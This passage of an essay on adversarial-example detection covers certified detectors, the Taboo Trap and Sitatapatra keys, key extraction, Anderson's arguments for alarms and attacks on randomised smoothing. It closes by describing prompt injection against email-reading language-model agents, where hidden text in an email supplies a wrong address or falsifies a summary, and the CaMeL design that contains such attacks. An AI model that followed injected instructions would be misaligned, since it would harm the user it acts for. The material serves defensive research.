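For most networks, any provable value of L is too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues estimate a local value instead. Their simpler detector takes the incoming image z and runs a short attack on it, looking for an image z′ within ε that gets a different label. Writing q(z′) for the lead that z's label still has on z′ (negative if the label has changed), the estimate is L′ = (q(z) − q(z′))/(√2·ε). The detector flags z if

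$$q(z) + q(z') \le \sqrt{2}\,L'\varepsilon.$$

Substituting the estimate turns the right-hand side into q(z) − q(z′), and the condition reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0, so the detector flags an image exactly when its own attack changes the label.

That is a sensible test. An adversarial example always has an image with a different label within ε, namely the clean original, and a good enough search will find one. The same test flags a clean image whenever an attack on it would succeed, so a fragile classifier produces many false alarms. The second detector also climbs from z to a nearby point where the margin is larger and uses the distance to it. Given the same z′, it flags everything the first one does and sometimes a little more. These are some of its results against BIM attacks:

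| Network and data | ℓ2 budget | Attacks flagged | Clean images flagged | Attacks "certified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.7% | 9.4% | 63.8% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 63.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 77.5% |

ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, has the best result in the table, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. A²D, an earlier detector without a certificate, caught 89.5% of the same attacks with 11.2% false positives. But the budget is so small that an attacker who spreads it evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image changes each pixel value by about a fifteenth of one brightness level.

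In the last column, an attack counts as certified if the detector rejects it and L′ is at least as large as a value that depends on the clean original. Researchers can check this in an experiment, but a defender who sees only the altered image can't. The condition also applies to one pair of images at a time, so the 63% doesn't mean that 63% of images are safe from every attack within the budget.

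Zhang and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that searched for altered images with the largest possible margin for the wrong class. On ImageNet at a budget of 0.1, the second detector still caught 99.0% of successful attacks, but the certified share fell from about 64% to 11.6%. Estimating L′ from more trial attacks raised the certified share to 92.6%, though it took more computation and produced a few more false alarms.

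The detection results are encouraging. At most 0.9% of adaptive attacks on ImageNet fooled the classifier and evaded the second detector, compared with 2.8% for the simpler detector. But seeking a large margin is only an indirect way to beat a detector that runs its own attack. A more direct attempt would look for altered images whose label the detector's short attack fails to change.

### Comparing the newer detector with CTT

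An appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper compares the two approaches. For PGD on CIFAR-10 at "ε = 0.02", it reports 100% detection with 6.0% false positives for their second detector, and 49.9% detection with 3.0% false positives for CTT-strict. However, the two results use different norms. The CTT figures come from the 2020 paper, where an attacker could change every value by 0.02, while Zhang and colleagues limit the ℓ2 length of the whole change to 0.02. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 0.02 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.11, or 55 times their limit.

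At an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, their detectors flagged more than 99% of clean CIFAR-10 images on a standard VGG16. Their ℓ∞ version caught every attack at ε = 2/255 but also flagged 90.5% of clean images. At the slightly larger budget of 0.01, CTT-strict flagged only 3.0% of clean images but caught just 17% of PGD attacks. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, neither method has both a high detection rate and few false alarms at these budgets.

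Zhang and colleagues made VGG16 more robust by training it on adversarial examples, which cut their second detector's false positive rate at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%. The detector still caught more than 99% of PGD attacks. CTT is still faster, because it only compares activations with a threshold during an ordinary pass through the network. The second detector has to attack every image it receives, and took 0.42 seconds per ImageNet image on a V100 graphics processor.

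## Keys, alarms and Anderson's view of the arms race

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system should stay secure even if an enemy captures it and learns everything about it except the key. The Cambridge group applied this principle to neural networks. They published their designs and proposed that each defender keep the choice of taboos secret. An attacker might then know exactly how the Taboo Trap works and still not know which activations set off the alarm in a particular network. A defender can also choose new taboos after an attack, but must then retrain the network and update every device that used the old ones.

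The key was mainly meant to prevent transfer, where an adversarial example built against one model also fools another. In *Sitatapatra* (2019), Shumailov and colleagues imagine a firm that uses the same classifier in bank-vault cameras and cheap home cameras. An attacker can't experiment on the vault's camera, but can buy a home camera, build adversarial images against it and use them at the bank. Training the two networks from different random starting points doesn't prevent this. When the group tried it with two ordinary ResNet18 networks, Carlini–Wagner images built on one cut the other's accuracy to 15%.

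### How Sitatapatra uses a key

Sitatapatra adds a detector and a guard to each convolutional layer, the kind of layer that slides small filters across an image. The detector puts each activation x through a polynomial and compares the result with a threshold t:

$$f_k(x) = a_n x^n + \dots + a_1 x + a_0, \qquad x \text{ is taboo if } f_k(x) > t.$$

The coefficients and t form the key. As in the Taboo Trap, training penalises the network for breaking taboos on normal images.

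The group's main tests used the keys 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6 and 0.1x² − x + 2 < 3. If x is the output of a ReLU, it can't be negative, so the first key caps it at about 0.28 and the second at about 10.9. Other polynomials can also set a minimum. The key x² − 22x + 120 < 10 allows only values between about 7.7 and 14.3, so an activation of zero is taboo.

The guard is a small network that strengthens some channels of the layer and weakens others, depending on the image. It multiplies each channel by a constant between 0 and 1, drawn at random with the key as the seed. Networks with different keys therefore learn different weights, and an attack that follows the gradients of one network should be less effective on another.

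The group built attacks on one ResNet18 and tried them on a second, using CIFAR-10 images. A dash marks an attack they didn't report for ordinary networks.

| Attack | Second network's accuracy, no keys | Second network's accuracy, different keys | Flagged, different keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 50% | 59% | 1% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | – | 45% | 1% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.15 | – | 24% | 93% |
| PGD, 50 steps | – | 61% | under 1% |
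| DeepFool, 50 steps | 88% | 77% | 8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 15% | 21% | 96% |

The keys only partly blocked transfer. According to the paper, large changes transfer well but set off the alarm, while small ones tend not to transfer. FGSM at ε = 0.05 falls between the two: the second network misclassified more than half of the images without setting off the alarm. DeepFool images transferred better between keyed networks than between ordinary ones, though the changes were also about five times as large. The paper lists the same accuracies on clean images for the ordinary and keyed networks, which looks like a copying error, so it's unclear how much the keys reduced accuracy.

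The alarm was weakest on LeNet5, the small MNIST network. It flagged none of the transferred PGD or DeepFool images and at most 5% of the ordinary Carlini–Wagner ones. It flagged no FGSM images at budgets up to ε = 0.35 and only 22% at ε = 0.6. *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* reports similar results for direct attacks on the protected network, with Sitatapatra catching between 0% and 7% in the MNIST comparison.

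Sitatapatra requires little extra computation. With a second-degree polynomial, the detector needs two multiply-add operations and one comparison per activation. The detector and guard together added between 0.6% and 7.5% to the computation, depending on the network.

### What the key protects

The Sitatapatra paper acknowledges that its defence falls short of Kerckhoffs's principle in one respect. Someone who has a protected device can build adversarial images against it just by watching its inputs and outputs, whereas a good cipher keeps its messages secret even from someone who can encrypt as many messages as they like. In the group's tests, PGD cut the accuracy of the attacked ResNet18 to 7% when the attacker could read the gradients directly, and to 8% when the attacker estimated them from the outputs. Not knowing the key therefore made almost no difference to the attack on that device,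 and the key can only limit how many other devices the same images will fool.

That still has value if different customers have different keys. The paper suggests a separate key for each bank and several dozen keys for mass-market products, much as some makers of pay-TV smartcards divided their cards into families. It describes a key for every cheap camera as impractical, since each key requires its own training.

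The keys also need to be different enough. Carlini–Wagner images built on a network with the key 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6 transferred almost completely to one with 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, though not in the other direction. For non-negative activations, these two keys set caps of about 0.22 and 0.28.

Different keys may also help a defender trace an attack to the device used to develop it, which cryptographers call traitor tracing. The group trained a statistical classifier on 5,000 adversarial images to recognise which of four keys the attacked network had used, and tested it on 10,000 more. It was right for 72% of FGSM images but only 40% of a mixture of FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images, where guessing would give about 25%. When it picked one of the two most distinctive keys for an image in the mixture, it was right more than 80% of the time, but it recognised fewer than 30% of the images built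 on those keys. At best this method identifies a family of devices, and a mass-market vendor would need to distinguish dozens of families.

### Why a large key space isn't enough

CTT uses a simpler key, the random mask that selects which units can trigger the alarm. Choosing 10 units out of 10,000 gives

$$\binom{10000}{10} \approx \frac{10000^{10}}{10!} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{33} \approx 2^{111}$$

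possible keys, far too many to try one by one.

But an attacker may not need to guess the key. In *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, Kupek, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) tested whether someone who has a keyed network can recover its key. In experiments on several models and datasets, with both a recently proposed method and their own extensions of it, they extracted secret key bits with relatively little effort. The method was probably the Taboo Trap. Pasquini supervised a master's thesis on the same problem at the University of Innsbruck, and its description, *Exploring the difficulty of hiding keys in neural networks*, cites the Taboo Trap as its only example of a defence.

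The number of possible keys does not address this, because it measures only how hard it is to guess the whole key at once. A combination lock with ten dials has ten billion combinations, but someone who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 100 tries. The number of keys also makes no difference to an attacker who keeps every activation low.

Anderson knew how hard it is to hide a secret in a device that an attacker can buy. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, his laboratory pioneered the use of lasers to read data from chip memory. Keeping the keys separate limits the damage, because an attacker who extracts the key from a home camera learns nothing about the bank's key. But the attacker can then evade the alarm more easily on every camera in the same family as the home camera.

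The *Curriculum Vitae*, dated September 2023, describes the keyed networks without mentioning key extraction. It says that adversarial images "will only fool the specific instance" of the classifier they were built against, and otherwise raise an alarm. This describes the aim fairly, but the Sitatapatra results fall well short of it.

### Why Anderson preferred alarms

In *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), Anderson and Shumailov made a wider case for detecting attacks. They began with an incident in Berkeley, where a food-delivery robot kept bumping into Shumailov until he stepped off the pavement. A robot that moves among the public can't authenticate everyone it meets, so they argued that it needs some sense of whether its surroundings are friendly or hostile. Adversarial examples, if it can detect them, are one sign of hostility.

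Part of the case came from the history of spam and malware. In *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*, his slides for a talk at KTH in Stockholm, Anderson says that when scanners began to search for fixed strings of code, virus writers made viruses that changed their own appearance. When filters began to block known senders, spammers sent their messages from other people's accounts. Later they corrupted the training data of filters that learned, for example by using accounts they controlled to mark spam as "not spam". Professional malware developers now test their products against the standard defences before releasing them. Anderson and Shumailov wanted defences to vary from copy to copy because, if every customer has the same fixed defence, an attack that beats one copy beats them all.

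They concluded that it is much easier to detect attacks and respond by other means than to build a model that resists them. Their example was sponge attacks, inputs designed to make a model use as much time or energy as possible. These slow a simple image classifier by perhaps 20%, but can slow a language-processing system by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The defender can limit how long the system may spend on any input. The attacking text also often looks odd, such as Russian with a few Chinese characters in it, and could set off an alarm. They compared a fragile component of this kind to a canary in a mine, because its failure warns the rest of the system.

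They explained the Taboo Trap by comparing the network to a well-mannered child who starts school and, within a week or two, comes home using words that would shock a grandmother, which shows that the child has been in new company. The comparison is a little misleading because the child has learned the words and may repeat them for years, while a network in use normally learns nothing from an adversarial image and breaks the taboo only while processing it. The alarm is therefore evidence about a single image, and the rest of the system has to keep a record to recognise a series of attacks.

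Such a record could make a mediocre detector much more useful. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and its detector performs as CTT-strict did on CIFAR-10, flagging 3% of clean images and about half of PGD images at ε = 0.02. It would raise a false alarm about every three seconds, far too often for a car to stop each time. But over ten seconds it would flag about 3 pictures in normal conditions and about 50 under attack, so a threshold of 20 would easily separate the two. This assumes that errors in successive pictures are independent, whereas a strange reflection might set off the alarm in every picture for several seconds. Ten seconds is also a long time for a car to wait.

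### The cost of falling back

A system also needs a safe way to respond to an alarm. Anderson and Shumailov suggested that a car might warn its occupants and come safely to a stop, and noted that some countries already require autonomous vehicles to have a simple backup system that can stop them without changing lane. Even this is difficult, because cars at roadworks often can't tell which lane they are in. Other systems have easier options. *CrossCert* mentions discarding the suspicious input, or passing it on with a warning.

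How much detection a defender wants depends on how much harm false alarms do. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about choosing between CTT's guarantee against false alarms and their own guarantee against missed attacks. A photo-sorting service can send many innocent pictures to a person for checking, but a car that brakes on a motorway needs its alarms to be right, which favours the kind of guarantee CTT attempted.

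Anderson's slides add to the argument for alarms the condition that attacks should be "possible, but rare and not scalable". The essay ends with a worry about attacks that do scale. In "stress jamming", the essay's term, an opponent floods an area with adversarial images to force robots and other systems into their cautious modes. One image that makes a car stop is a nuisance, but thousands could block a city's traffic. The name comes from the harm that chronic stress does to people, whose fight-or-flight response evolved for brief emergencies.

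Keys may make stress jamming easier. According to Anderson's *Curriculum Vitae*, an adversarial image fools only the network it was built for and sets off the alarm on all the others. If so, one printed image could stop a whole fleet. The attacker would only have to break a taboo, not change any labels. Anderson and Shumailov left stress jamming for future research.

The claim that detection is easier is also disputed. *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* states that detection may seem easier but hasn't proved so in practice, because adaptive attacks broke most of the published methods. Tramèr's theorem also counts against the claim. The disagreement is partly about the standard for success, since the critics ask whether a detector can withstand the best attack within a budget, while Anderson asked whether a whole system could limit its losses to attackers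 who mostly choose cheap methods. An imperfect alarm can help with that. However, malware developers who test their products against the standard defences are adaptive attackers, so the history Anderson relied on also supports the critics.

### Alarms along the whole pipeline

A detector inside the classifier can't help if the attacker interferes with training. The KTH slides describe attacks in which Anderson, Shumailov and others changed the order of the training examples but not the data or labels. For example, someone could bias a credit-scoring model against women by starting its training with ten rich men and ten poor women. Anderson concluded that defenders need alarms for bad outputs and, where possible, at every stage from training to use.

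He also suggested monitoring the queries sent to a model, which might be the easiest way to notice someone trying to copy it. Monitoring could help protect a keyed network that runs as an online service, because an attacker who has to estimate gradients from its outputs must send many queries, but it can't protect a network in a camera that the attacker has taken home.

Anderson put his general view most directly in the abstract of a June 2021 talk (University of Edinburgh, *ICSA Colloquium/SPT Seminar*, 2024). He called for less effort on designing "secure" classifiers and more on designing secure systems that use classifiers as components and also check that inputs and outputs are sensible.

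### Proofs and random numbers

Anderson distrusted security proofs, partly because one of his own had failed. Before starting his doctorate, he used a formal logic to prove the security of UEPS, an electronic purse. The proof showed that each electronic cheque was fresh and used the right key. But UEPS actually encrypted with a pair of keys, and he later found that the design didn't bind the two together properly. He described this failure and several others in a lecture in Munich in December 2022, including one involving SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote computers. Cryptographers proved SSH's encryption secure in 2002, but in 2009 others broke it using an encrypted length field that the proof's model had left out.

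CTT's certificate could fail in the same way, because its model leaves out the cropping, masking and blurring that the phishing attackers in the NIST example used. The strict claim also depends on a condition that can't normally be met. A sceptic about proofs would expect both problems, and would want a fallback even for a detector with a valid certificate.

The word "certifiable" can mislead. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) points out that security engineers use "certification" for a proof that software does exactly what its designers intended. In machine learning, it usually means only that no small change to a particular input will alter the label, and often only with high probability.

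Their paper attacks randomised smoothing, a widely used way to produce such certificates. The method adds random noise to an image thousands of times and records how often the classifier gives each label. If the most common label has a probability of at least p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a probability of 90% gives a radius of 0.32 and 99% gives 0.58.

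The formula assumes that the noise is normally distributed. Dahiya and colleagues tampered with the random number generator so that the noise wasn't, and tested this on 500 CIFAR-10 images. When they made all the noise positive, it covered only a small part of the space around each image, and the certified radius grew by a factor of up to 81. It grew by at least half for 28% of the images on which the original and tampered versions agreed.

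The abstract describes the attacks as hard to detect, but the version that reached a factor of 81 failed NIST's basic frequency test in all 1,000 runs on sequences of a million bits. A subtler version passed a standard test for normal noise and inflated the radius by a factor of up to 6. The frequency test usually detected this version too, but only on sequences much longer than the 100 bits that NIST recommends as a minimum.

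This attack can't alter CTT's interval bounds, because calculating them requires no random sampling, but weak random numbers could still expose CTT's key. If the defender picks the mask with a generator that starts from a 32-bit seed, there are at most 2³² possible masks instead of 2¹¹¹, and an attacker who knows the generator can list them all.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Shumailov has continued to work on defences since Anderson's death. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, concerns language models that act on a user's behalf, for example by reading email and operating other software. A prompt injection is text in an email or web page that such a model follows as if it were an instruction. Adaptive attacks have defeated many prompt injection detectors.

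Their system, CaMeL, assumes that attackers will sometimes deceive the model and limits what they can achieve by doing so, so it doesn't depend on detection. One model turns the user's request into a short program before any untrusted text arrives. A second model, which can't operate any software, extracts information from that text. Ordinary code then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against security rules.

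Suppose a user asks the system to send a report to the address given in a colleague's email. Hidden text in the email can't add a new step, such as deleting files, but it could supply the wrong address, which the security rules would have to catch. If the user only wants a summary of the email, hidden text could still make the summary false.
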